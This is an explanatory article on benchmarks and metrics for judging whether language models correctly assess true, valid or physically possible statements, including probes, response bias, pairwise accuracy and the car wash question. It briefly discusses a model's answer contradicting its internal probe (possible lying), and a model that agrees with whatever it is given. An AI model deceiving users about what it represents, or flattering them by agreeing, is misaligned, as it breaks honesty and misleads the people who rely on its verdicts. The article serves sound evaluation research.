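# Can large language models reliably judge whether physical and logical statements are true?

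## What does it mean for a language model to judge a statement true or false?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people routinely ask them whether statements are true. Researchers test how well models can judge this by giving them statements whose truth is already established and recording the labels they assign, such as "true", "false", "valid" or "impossible".

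What makes a verdict correct depends on the kind of statement. "Ice sinks in water" is false because water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than water, so it floats. "If the meeting ended before lunch began, the two overlapped" is false because of the order of events, and judging it requires no knowledge of meetings. "If every glark is a blim and no blim is a trod, then no glark is a trod" is true because of its logical form, whatever the invented words mean. These distinctions are not entirely sharp. The sentence about lunch becomes a matter of logic once "before" and "overlap" are defined, and physical statements nearly always carry unstated conditions (an ice cube made of heavy water sinks in ordinary water).

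### Truth, plausibility, validity and satisfiability

A statement is true if things are as it describes them, and plausible if it fits what people expect. The statement that Venus takes longer to spin once on its axis than to go round the Sun is true but sounds wrong. The difference matters here because a program that has learned from text can readily pick up which things usually go together. Many tests measure plausibility. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), a benchmark of basic world knowledge, has models match a text with a plausible or an implausible context. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) used sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and the same sentence ending in "interview", so a model could do well on them and still misjudge the statement about Venus.

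Validity is a property of arguments and formulas. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every possible case in which its premises hold, so a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, built thousands of test questions from patterns like the following two. "Savir will probably be at the party, so he might be there" is valid. "Savir will probably be there and Ashwin will probably be there, so probably both will" reads smoothly but is invalid, because if each comes with probability 0.6, independently of the other, the probability that both come is only 0.36.

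A statement is satisfiable if it is true in at least one possible case, which is a much weaker requirement than validity. "Savir is at the party and Ashwin is not" is satisfiable but not valid, while "Savir is at the party and Savir is not" is neither. A statement is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. So the correct answer can be yes when a model is asked whether a statement *could* be true and no when it is asked whether the same statement *must* be true.

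### Three ways to read a verdict

The obvious method is to ask the model and read its answer, but this requires a rule for turning text into a verdict. Hasan and colleagues read the first token of each reply as Yes or No, labeled anything else "uncertain", and counted it as an error. For one small model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, 61.5% of replies were uncertain, so most of the errors behind its 20.2% accuracy were missing verdicts.

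Researchers can also look at the probabilities behind the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six openly downloadable base models (models before the further training that turns them into assistants) and their post-trained versions whether statements were true or false, and computed

$$dv = \log P(\text{True}) - \log P(\text{False}).$$

A positive value counts as a verdict of "true". If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.3, then $dv = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Laubrock averaged the value over both orders of the answer options, because a model may give a higher probability to whichever option comes first. The value is more informative than the printed answer, since a model that gives "True" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% may both print "True".

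Testers can also skip the question and compare the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences, or to different endings of one sentence. Hu and Levy tested GPT-3-generation models on grammar and plausibility, and found that comparing probabilities generally worked as well as asking the model, or better. They concluded that a model's failure when prompted is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, which is one reason testers prefer to compare two statements that differ in a single detail. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold.

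The remaining method ignores the output. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took the activations at the final token of each labelled statement, subtracted the average to get $\tilde h$, and fitted a list of weights $w$ so that

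$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One might suspect that a classifier with thousands of weights could "find" truth anywhere. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by scrambling a model, Llama-3.1-8B, back to random weights. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one. Probes on the random model reached 0.50 to 0.58, close to guessing; on the real one they reached 1.0.

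### Why the readings disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example question "Is Sting a police officer?" Sting is a singer, formerly of a band named The Police. A language model gave high probability to "yes", while a probe on the model's internal state favoured "no".

It is tempting to conclude that the model knew better and lied. Liu and colleagues looked at how such disagreements were distributed in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and mostly found something duller. Usually either the probe or the answer was uncertain, and confident contradiction was common on only one of their three datasets. Combining the two readings beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so each carried some information that the other lacked. I would add to this, if the first person were allowed, a plain mechanical point:

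[Correction: the last sentence above breaks the third-person rule and should read: "There is also a plain mechanical reason for the readings to differ."]

The probe is a separate program fitted to labelled examples, whereas the printed answer also depends on the wording of the question, the later layers and the choice of an answer word. On Laubrock's negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect that information until after post-training.

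The probe can also be wrong. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B using affirmative statements about cities, and those probes sorted the negated versions almost perfectly backwards.

### Why the same prompt can give two answers

A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Usually it picks at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If "True" has probability 0.7 and "False" 0.3 at temperature 1, ten runs will give about three "False" answers, although the model has not changed. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "True" rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

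In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different versions. All the texts matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of additions slightly changes the result, and that order varies with how many requests the server is handling together. With code that kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. Rounding differences this small should change a one-word verdict only when the two labels are almost equally probable.

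Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, leave more to chance because each step is a series of random choices. Two chains of steps can end in different verdicts, but they don't always. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports sending one prompt twice to DeepSeek's R1, which ignores the temperature setting, and getting two different derivations with the same correct answer. Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level wherever they could, so their published scores describe immediate answers and may be a poor guide to how the same models perform when they reason first.

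### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Take an invented test of 100 statements, 80 true and 20 false.

| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| False statements | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (76 + 6)/100 = 82%, and the error rate is the remaining 18%. The model does only slightly better than a program that always prints "true", which would score 80%. It judges 95% of the true statements correctly but only 30% of the false ones. This imbalance is response bias, a tendency to give one verdict more often regardless of the statement. Hasan and colleagues measure it by subtracting the accuracy on false statements from the accuracy on true ones (here 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65). They also report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the floor.

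*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) reports results very similar to those in this table. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false, counting a hypothesis as true if the original study had supported it. In mid-2025 GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time on unsupported hypotheses. These figures imply that at most about 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported, so answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76%. The paper's correction for chance reduces the model's score to 60%, but this is still far too generous because it assumes that a guesser gets half right, even though most of the hypotheses were supported.

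A model can show little bias toward answering Yes or No and still judge statements poorly. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of only +0.03, but its answers were close to random guessing. Qwen3-0.6B, which nearly always answered Yes, had a bias of +0.84 and scored 54.8%.

Signal detection theory, which Laubrock borrows from psychology, distinguishes the two problems. Sensitivity is how well a model's scores separate true statements from false ones, and the criterion is the score above which the model answers "true". Adding 2 to every $dv$ will make the model answer "true" far more often, but it won't change the order of the statements, and hence the AUROC. Moving the criterion can correct that kind of bias, but it won't help a model whose scores do not separate the statements.

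The bias can also run towards disagreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), switching English questions from neutral A/B options to yes/no pushed all five models towards "no". Part of the effect may be unrelated to the statement being judged. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" combines the verdict with a preference for the word and for the option's position.

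### Knowledge, use and repetition

A model that wrongly judges "ice sinks in water" to be true may lack the fact that ice floats, or it may have the fact and explain it correctly elsewhere but fail to apply it to this sentence. Rewording the question helps to distinguish these cases. A probe also helps, although Liu and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

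Only repeated runs can show whether a model applies a fact every time. Cicek and colleagues gave the model each hypothesis ten times. In 2025, it judged 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly on all ten runs. They present the remaining 27.1% as inconsistency, but the model was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses and gave mixed verdicts on only 13.2%. A majority vote over repeated runs could correct some of the mixed cases, but none of those the model got wrong every time.

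## How should test statements be built and scored?

If the true statements in a test are all sensible and the false ones are all absurd, like "Bricks are afraid of rain", a model can judge every statement correctly just by spotting absurdity. A useful test needs false statements that resemble true ones, and its makers also have to be sure that those statements are false. These aims conflict, because the more a false statement resembles a true one, the more likely some reader is to find a sense in which it is true.

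### Where the statements and labels come from

Researchers write the sentences in many tests by hand. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, describe a classic example, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a trophy does not fit in a suitcase "because it was too big". Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Writing by hand lets researchers choose which piece of knowledge each sentence tests and check every label. But it is slow, so such tests tend to be small. Also, if a writer habitually uses "always" more often in false statements than in true ones, a model can do well by reacting to that word. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, added machine-made falsehoods to the training data for a model that rates common-sense statements, in case it overfitted the patterns of human question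 writers.

Crowdsourcing brings in many more writers. In *COM2SENSE* (2021), online workers wrote statements while a language model judged them, so workers saw immediately whether the model had got a statement wrong. This filters out easy statements, but a model can also get a statement wrong because it is ambiguous or mislabelled, so other people have to check the results. Statements that were hard for a 2021 model may not be hard for today's models. And because the workers were looking for that model's weaknesses, its error rate on their statements will overstate its error rate on ordinary ones.

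Templates make test statements much easier to produce. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025), a study of models compressed to save memory, contains the false statement "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'", which becomes true when "means" is changed to "does not mean". A program can fill in the template with any word in a dictionary and use the dictionary to label each statement true or false. The study also joins statements with "It is the case both that … and that …". It samples them so that half of the combinations are true and the truth of one part is independent of the truth of the other.

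Even when half the statements are true and half are false, a model can score well above chance by judging only the first of a statement's two parts. If the parts are independent and equally likely to be true, each must be true with probability $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for both to be true half the time. A model that judges the first part perfectly and ignores the second is right whenever the first part is false (29% of cases) and whenever both are true (50%), so it scores 79%.

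Programs can also make false statements by corrupting true ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues took entries from databases of common-sense facts and replaced the subject with a random one. They concede that the results are relatively easy to spot and that some may be true by accident. For multiple-choice questions, they had a small language model propose 50 answers and kept the three least probable, provided that each had a probability below 0.15. Manual inspection had suggested that answers above this cutoff were more often plausible. The cutoff makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the most convincing wrong answers, which would be the most useful in a test. Automation does allow large datasets, in this case about 7 million statements. *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* (2025) derives 39,000 test items from similar databases.

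For formulas, a program can guarantee the label. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, generated random logical formulas and ran a solver, MiniSat, which determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the conditions. Then they looked for a near-twin of each unsatisfiable formula with the opposite label. They tried reversing one variable in one condition (from $x$ to "not $x$" or back), then swapping in a different variable, then deleting a condition, and stopped as soon as the solver found the edited formula satisfiable. Four conditions are enough to show the idea:

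- $a$ or $b$
- $a$ or not $b$
- not $a$ or $b$
- not $a$ or not $b$

No assignment satisfies all four conditions. Changing the last "not $b$" to "$b$" makes them satisfiable, because setting both variables to true then meets every condition. Programs can generate an unlimited supply of such statements whose labels are certain, and adding variables makes the task harder. Programs can generate statements about the order of events in a similar way.

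A test can have guaranteed labels and still be unbalanced. When random formulas have few conditions per variable, almost all are satisfiable, and when they have many, almost none are. For conditions with three parts, the switch comes at about 4.26 conditions per variable. A program that always prints "satisfiable" would score near 100% on formulas well below that ratio and near 0% on formulas well above it. The labels are also guaranteed only for the formulas themselves. If someone rewrites a formula as a story about party guests, the English may not mean quite the same thing.

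### A true/false test made of pairs

*COM2SENSE* is a good model for building a true/false test. It contains 3,985 pairs of similarly worded statements, one true and one false. An invented example is "A full kettle takes longer to boil than a half-full one" paired with "A half-full kettle takes longer to boil than a full one." The pairs cover physical, social and temporal knowledge. The researchers also sorted them by whether they involve a comparison or a cause, and by whether they require reasoning with numbers. Workers wrote the pairs with the instant model feedback described above, and a round of validation followed.

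Judging each statement on its own is more demanding than multiple choice, where a model only has to find the better option. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that existing models did worse when they judged candidate answers one at a time than when they answered the original multiple-choice question. They suspected that seeing all the options together had let the models compare them.

*COM2SENSE* counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both statements correctly. After training on part of the dataset, the best model in 2021, UnifiedQA-3B, judged about 71% of single statements correctly, but only about 51% of pairs. People scored about 95% on both measures.

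### Pairwise accuracy

Let there be $M$ pairs. Write $A_i = 1$ if the model judges the true member of pair $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and define $B_i$ in the same way for the false member. The accuracies on true and false members are

$$r_1 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} B_i,$$

ordinary accuracy is $(r_1 + r_2)/2$, and pairwise accuracy is

$$PA = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i B_i.$$

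Zhang and colleagues call the same quantity the Accurate Differentiation Rate, with satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas in place of true and false statements. They give its bounds:

$$\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1) \;\le\; PA \;\le\; \min(r_1, r_2).$$

The upper bound holds because a model cannot get both members of a pair right more often than it gets either one right. The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two errors fall in the same pair. The model then gets one member wrong in $(1 - r_1) + (1 - r_2)$ of the pairs and both right in the remaining $r_1 + r_2 - 1$.

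| Behaviour | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Accuracy | Bounds on $PA$ | $PA$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on true members, mediocre on false ones | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.25 because the two guesses are independent, and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A model can score lower than that without any overall bias towards "true". For example, a model that reacts only to the topic might answer "true" to both sentences about kettles and "false" to both sentences about trains. If it answers "true" for half the topics, it has the same $r_1$ and $r_2$ as random guessing, but its pairwise accuracy is 0. A score below 0.25 therefore suggests that the model is missing the detail that separates the two sentences in a pair, whereas random guessing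 alone can produce a score of 0.25.

The gap between ordinary accuracy and pairwise accuracy (PA) shows how often a model gives both statements in a pair the same verdict. When it does, it gets exactly one of them right, which adds half a pair's worth to ordinary accuracy and nothing to pairwise accuracy. The share of pairs with identical verdicts is therefore $2 \times (\text{accuracy} - PA)$. For UnifiedQA-3B, the verdict stayed the same in about 40% of pairs, even though the change between the two statements reversed the truth.

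In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the development set of *COM2SENSE* but did not report pairwise accuracy. They asked the models about each statement separately, scored "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, broke ties with a little random noise, and counted a pair as correct if the true statement scored higher. ChatGPT scored 76.7% and GPT-4 94%. A pair with identical verdicts earns half a point on average, so these scores estimate ordinary accuracy. By the same bounds, pairwise accuracy is roughly 88% to 94% for GPT-4 and 53% to 77% for ChatGPT. GPT-4's scores across the study's datasets are nearly all whole numbers, which suggests samples of about 100 items, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, GPT-4 was already close to the human score and is now more than three years old, so the test can have little room left to distinguish current models.

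The ordinary error rate, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are still useful alongside pairwise accuracy. The ordinary error rate is what someone who gives a model single statements will see, and only $r_1$ and $r_2$ show the direction of a model's bias.

### When people disagree about the label

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect model will score 98%, and its pairwise accuracy will be only 96% if the wrong labels all fall in different pairs. A large share of a strong model's apparent errors may therefore be labeling errors.

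Kejriwal and colleagues measured how much people disagree. They took 2,000 very simple sentences from ComVE, a benchmark that provides a single set of labels for pairs such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". On a crowdsourcing site, 244 workers rated the sentences as plausible or implausible without seeing the other sentence in the pair. Five workers rated each sentence. They were unanimous on 1,249 sentences but disagreed on more than a third, splitting four to one on 497 and three to two on 254.

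The researchers then gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each group.

| Workers' votes | Share of sentences | ChatGPT's accuracy, majority label | ChatGPT's accuracy, published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 25% | 90% | 86% |
| 3–2 | 13% | 70% | 76% |

The choice of labels changes the score by four to six points in the disputed groups, but in opposite directions, so the changes almost cancel out in the total here. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy is about 90.6% with the majority labels and 90.4% with the published ones. Errors on unanimous sentences can most safely be attributed to the model.

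Annotators can disagree for reasons other than an ambiguous sentence. Some workers are careless, and ComVE's labels record which of two sentences is *more* plausible, which is an easier question than whether one sentence is plausible by itself. But disagreement also appeared when six PhD students or researchers from the organisations running the study labelled a second benchmark, about everyday situations such as camping. Measured against the majority of the other five, each annotator's accuracy was typically above 85%, well short of perfect. Statements like "It takes 1 h to set up a small tent" make the disagreement easy to understand.

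The answer format made some difference. The annotators labelled the same material both as true or false and on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to two values. In three of the four situations, the annotators' overall rates of positive answers were closer together with the true/false format. On the bad-weather questions, the standard deviation of those rates fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Differences in these rates are the human counterpart of response bias. Agreement on individual statements did not clearly improve, so a simpler answer format does not make up for vague wording.

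Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, object to giving each statement a fixed label. People vary enormously in what they regard as common sense, so a benchmark designer's labels may reflect one person's view of the obvious. They propose comparing a model's judgements with those of a whole population. That seems right for statements about manners or camping, but it is much less convincing for "ice sinks in water", which would remain false even if most people believed it, and it doesn't apply to a formula that a solver has checked. Testers who want to measure judgements of truth can make labels less dependent on one person's view by stating the conditions ("pure ice in fresh water"), having several people label each statement independently, and keeping the votes so that others can examine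 the disputed items.

### "Cannot be determined"

Kejriwal and colleagues had statements about camping annotated, including one that a couple, Fred and Linda, plan a 5-mile hike for the first day of their trip. The background text mentions that the couple want to do day hikes, but it doesn't mention the first day. The sensible answer is that nobody can tell, but a true/false test doesn't allow that answer.

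*Quantized but Deceptive* describes CommonClaim, a collection of 20,000 statements that a GPT-3 model wrote and people labelled as true, false or neither. Other researchers later dropped the "neither" items to obtain a balanced true/false set. This simplifies scoring but removes the cases in which a careful judge would decline to answer.

In logic, the third label can be as exact as the other two. "Savir or Ashwin is at the party" implies neither that Savir is there nor that he isn't. A solver can establish this by checking that the premise is consistent with each of "Savir is there" and "Savir is not there". For statements about the world, the label covers several cases. The text may leave out a fact, a word like "small" may be vague, or the answer may be settled but unknown to the model. Only the last case reflects a gap in the model's knowledge, and a test that uses one label for all three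 cannot distinguish it from the others.

A third option also gives a model somewhere to hide, so testers have to decide what an abstention is worth. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and an abstention earns nothing. A model whose verdict has probability $p$ of being correct gains on average $p - c(1 - p)$ by answering, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

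With a penalty of $c = 1$ for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with $c = 3$ only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in a plain accuracy score, it should always guess.

### Asking separately for verification and refutation

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, detect the same uncertainty without offering a third option. They ask the model in two separate prompts whether it can verify an answer to a question and whether it can refute that answer. They repeat each prompt three times and take the majority reply. In their examples, the model verifies "Penguins are birds" and fails to refute it, so the statement counts as true. It refutes "Penguins fly" and fails to verify it, so that statement counts as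 false. It can neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because the answer depends on whom one counts as the discoverer.

In May 2025 they tried this on six models, all of them now old, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave these combinations of replies:

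| Verified? | Refuted? | Interpretation | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 21% | 23% |
| No | Yes | False | 38% | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction | 30% | 31% |
| No | No | Gap | 11% | 11% |

A single true/false question would have turned all the contradictions and gaps into confident-looking verdicts. The method also catches a model that agrees with whatever it is given, because such a model would both verify and refute every statement, producing only contradictions. It would similarly score zero on pairwise accuracy.

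When Allen and colleagues counted only the clear verdicts from the two-sided method, the larger models' macro F1 was 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 for a single true/false question. Macro F1 averages the two labels' F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses. However, the two-sided method gave a clear verdict on only about 59% of GPQA items and 58% of SimpleQA items, and almost any method scores better if it can skip hard items. A fairer comparison would let models abstain on the same share of items when asked the single question, but the baselines did not include this.

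Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With macro F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, the two-sided method on GPQA gives about 41 correct and 18 wrong verdicts per 100 items, while the single question gives about 63 correct and 37 wrong. Under the scoring rule above, the two-sided method scores higher once the penalty for a wrong verdict exceeds about 1.2 times the credit for a correct one. The two-sided method also used about twice as many tokens as the single question and took nearly three times as long.

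The number of contradictions should be interpreted with caution because it depends heavily on the prompts. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 6% of the SimpleQA items with short, direct prompts, and on 56% with prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis. Those longer prompts told the model, when verifying, that its goal was "not to find fault", and when refuting, to focus on "building an affirmative case" against the answer. A model that follows both instructions will argue each side in turn, so some of the resulting contradictions will reflect the prompts more than any conflict in what it has learned about the question.

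## Can models tell what is physically possible?

Some researchers test this by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to possible and impossible sentences, without asking it anything. Others ask the model for advice or a prediction and read its answer. The first kind of test has mostly covered models from 2025 or earlier, while the second has covered several from 2026.

### Comparing sentence probabilities

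Each item in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* has two contexts and two target sentences. One item begins "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left", and in its second context Ali turns right instead. The targets place the piano to Ali's right and to Ali's left. Turning left leaves the piano on the right, so the first target, $T_1$, fits the first context, $C_1$, and $T_2$ fits $C_2$. A model earns a full point if both of these inequalities hold, and half a point if only one does:

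$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2), \qquad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1).$$

Each inequality compares the same target after two different contexts, so a general preference for "right" over "left" doesn't raise a model's score, and guessing scores 50%.

The 4,374 items cover 11 domains. Six concern the physical world (for example, how objects move, what materials do and where things are), and the others deal with social life, people's preferences and quantities. In 2024 the researchers tested 20 openly downloadable models. The best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models did worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 62% and the best reached 75%, compared with 96% for people. They averaged 86% on social interactions, such as whether someone is helping or hindering.

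The human figure comes from 1,262 recruits in the United States, who rated the plausibility of each combination from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded raters who agreed poorly with the rest, which may have raised the score a little. The comparison is also uneven, because the models' scores come from probabilities. When the researchers asked the models for the same 1-to-5 ratings, nearly all did worse, and many gave every item the same rating. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao is to the south once Chao turns around.

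The researchers built five versions of the test by putting different names, objects and places into the same templates. These changes should not affect scores, but the scores of two small models varied by 7 percentage points between versions, compared with 2 points for humans.

An implausible combination in EWOK may be impossible or just odd. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …", completed with one of five words.

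| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The study covered 35 base models, from families including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. All were tested on 154 English sentence pairs per comparison, and those trained on Mandarin were also tested on 57 Mandarin pairs. A model was right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. Choosing "doctor" over "stamp" is easy because "doctor" is possible, typical and related to the context. Choosing "guest" over "medication" is harder because "medication" is related to the context but impossible. Every model scored at or below chance on pairs of this harder kind, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is strange but possible, and the same sentence ending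 in "brake", which is impossible.

Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues also tested copies of Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), saved at different points in training. Scores generally improved with training on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

In all the study's impossible sentences, a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do, so the study doesn't test whether models know what floats or melts. Common impossible words and rare possible ones also lowered the score.

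Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result. They wrote 70 phrases with four endings each, such as baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable, since nobody can even imagine it). For each ending they computed the surprisal,

$$S = -\log P(\text{ending} \mid \text{phrase}),$$

averaged over the ending's tokens, so that less probable endings get higher values. In all five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal rose at each step from probable to inconceivable. A baseline that only counted word sequences in a text collection of 2.6 trillion tokens failed to separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words tend to occur together.

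The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Hu and colleagues report category averages, which can be in the right order even if a model gets many individual pairs wrong. They also didn't try to make relatedness misleading. In their published examples, the improbable endings (snow for chilling a drink, detergent for washing hair) are at least as closely related to the activity as the impossible ones (fire, a rainbow), so a model that relied on relatedness would often be right. They tracked another model, OLMo-7B, through training and found that it separated improbable from impossible endings later than impossible from inconceivable ones.

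### Why a sentence's probability is not a verdict

A model's probability for a sentence estimates how likely that text is to appear, and how often people write something doesn't depend only on whether it is true. After "The Moon is made of", a good model should give "cheese" a higher probability than "anorthosite", the rock that makes up much of the lunar crust, because people write "cheese" there more often. The same model can still answer "no" when asked whether the Moon is made of cheese. Writers also rarely mention obvious facts, such as that bananas are yellow, because their readers already know them.

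Hu and colleagues asked people to rate the likelihood of events on a scale from 0 to 100. People rated the impossible events 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' surprisals nevertheless separated the two categories, so surprisal here does not simply measure how likely an event is.

A below-chance score on "guest" against "medication" therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot would say a medication can discover a cure. Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models and never asked them whether an event was possible. Their result does rule out using raw sentence probabilities to detect impossible events, at least in models like these. EWOK is less exposed to this problem because the target stays the same. In that test, probabilities gave better results than written ratings.

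### The car wash question

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which of two pulley systems, drawn in computer code, gave the greater mechanical advantage. The models could usually tell a working system from one with randomly scattered parts (an F1 score of 0.8). When the other system was properly connected but transferred no force to the weight, their F1 score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give.

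A much simpler question became famous in February 2026. A user says they want to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original social media post recommended walking.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* then put the question to many more models, as a forced choice between the two answers. According to daily.dev, a site for programmers, 11 of the 53 models were right on a single run, and only five were right on all ten runs of a repeat test: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

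Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said to drive. Some of the others may have answered without reading it, but the result still makes it hard to claim that everyone would get it right.

A model may answer correctly just because it favours driving, even if its answer doesn't depend on whether the car needs to be there. Li and colleagues checked this by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash. The person can walk there, so a model whose answer depends on whether the car is needed should change its answer.

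They first varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven openly downloadable models and computed

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive}).$$

For a trip to a coffee shop, $s$ should start out positive and fall as the distance $d$ grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance. In fact the two curves had much the same shape in every model:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

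with $\delta$ a negative number. The need to bring the car pushed each model some way towards driving, but distance still affected the answer. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving throughout, but its curve also sloped. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away ($s = 0.9$), so an average shift of $-2.5$ was enough to bring it below zero.

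The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes a physical or practical obstacle. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Ten models answered each version seven times. The table gives the share of answers that treated the obstacle as present when it was there, the share that still did so after the edit removed it, and the difference between the two. The difference is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose answers don't change with the edit.

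| | Obstacle present | Obstacle removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Based on the first column alone, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first and GPT-5.4 would seem nearly as good as the people. The second column shows that all the models were too cautious and often avoided an obstacle that no longer existed. This is a form of response bias, which testers cannot detect if they only ask questions like the original car wash one. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

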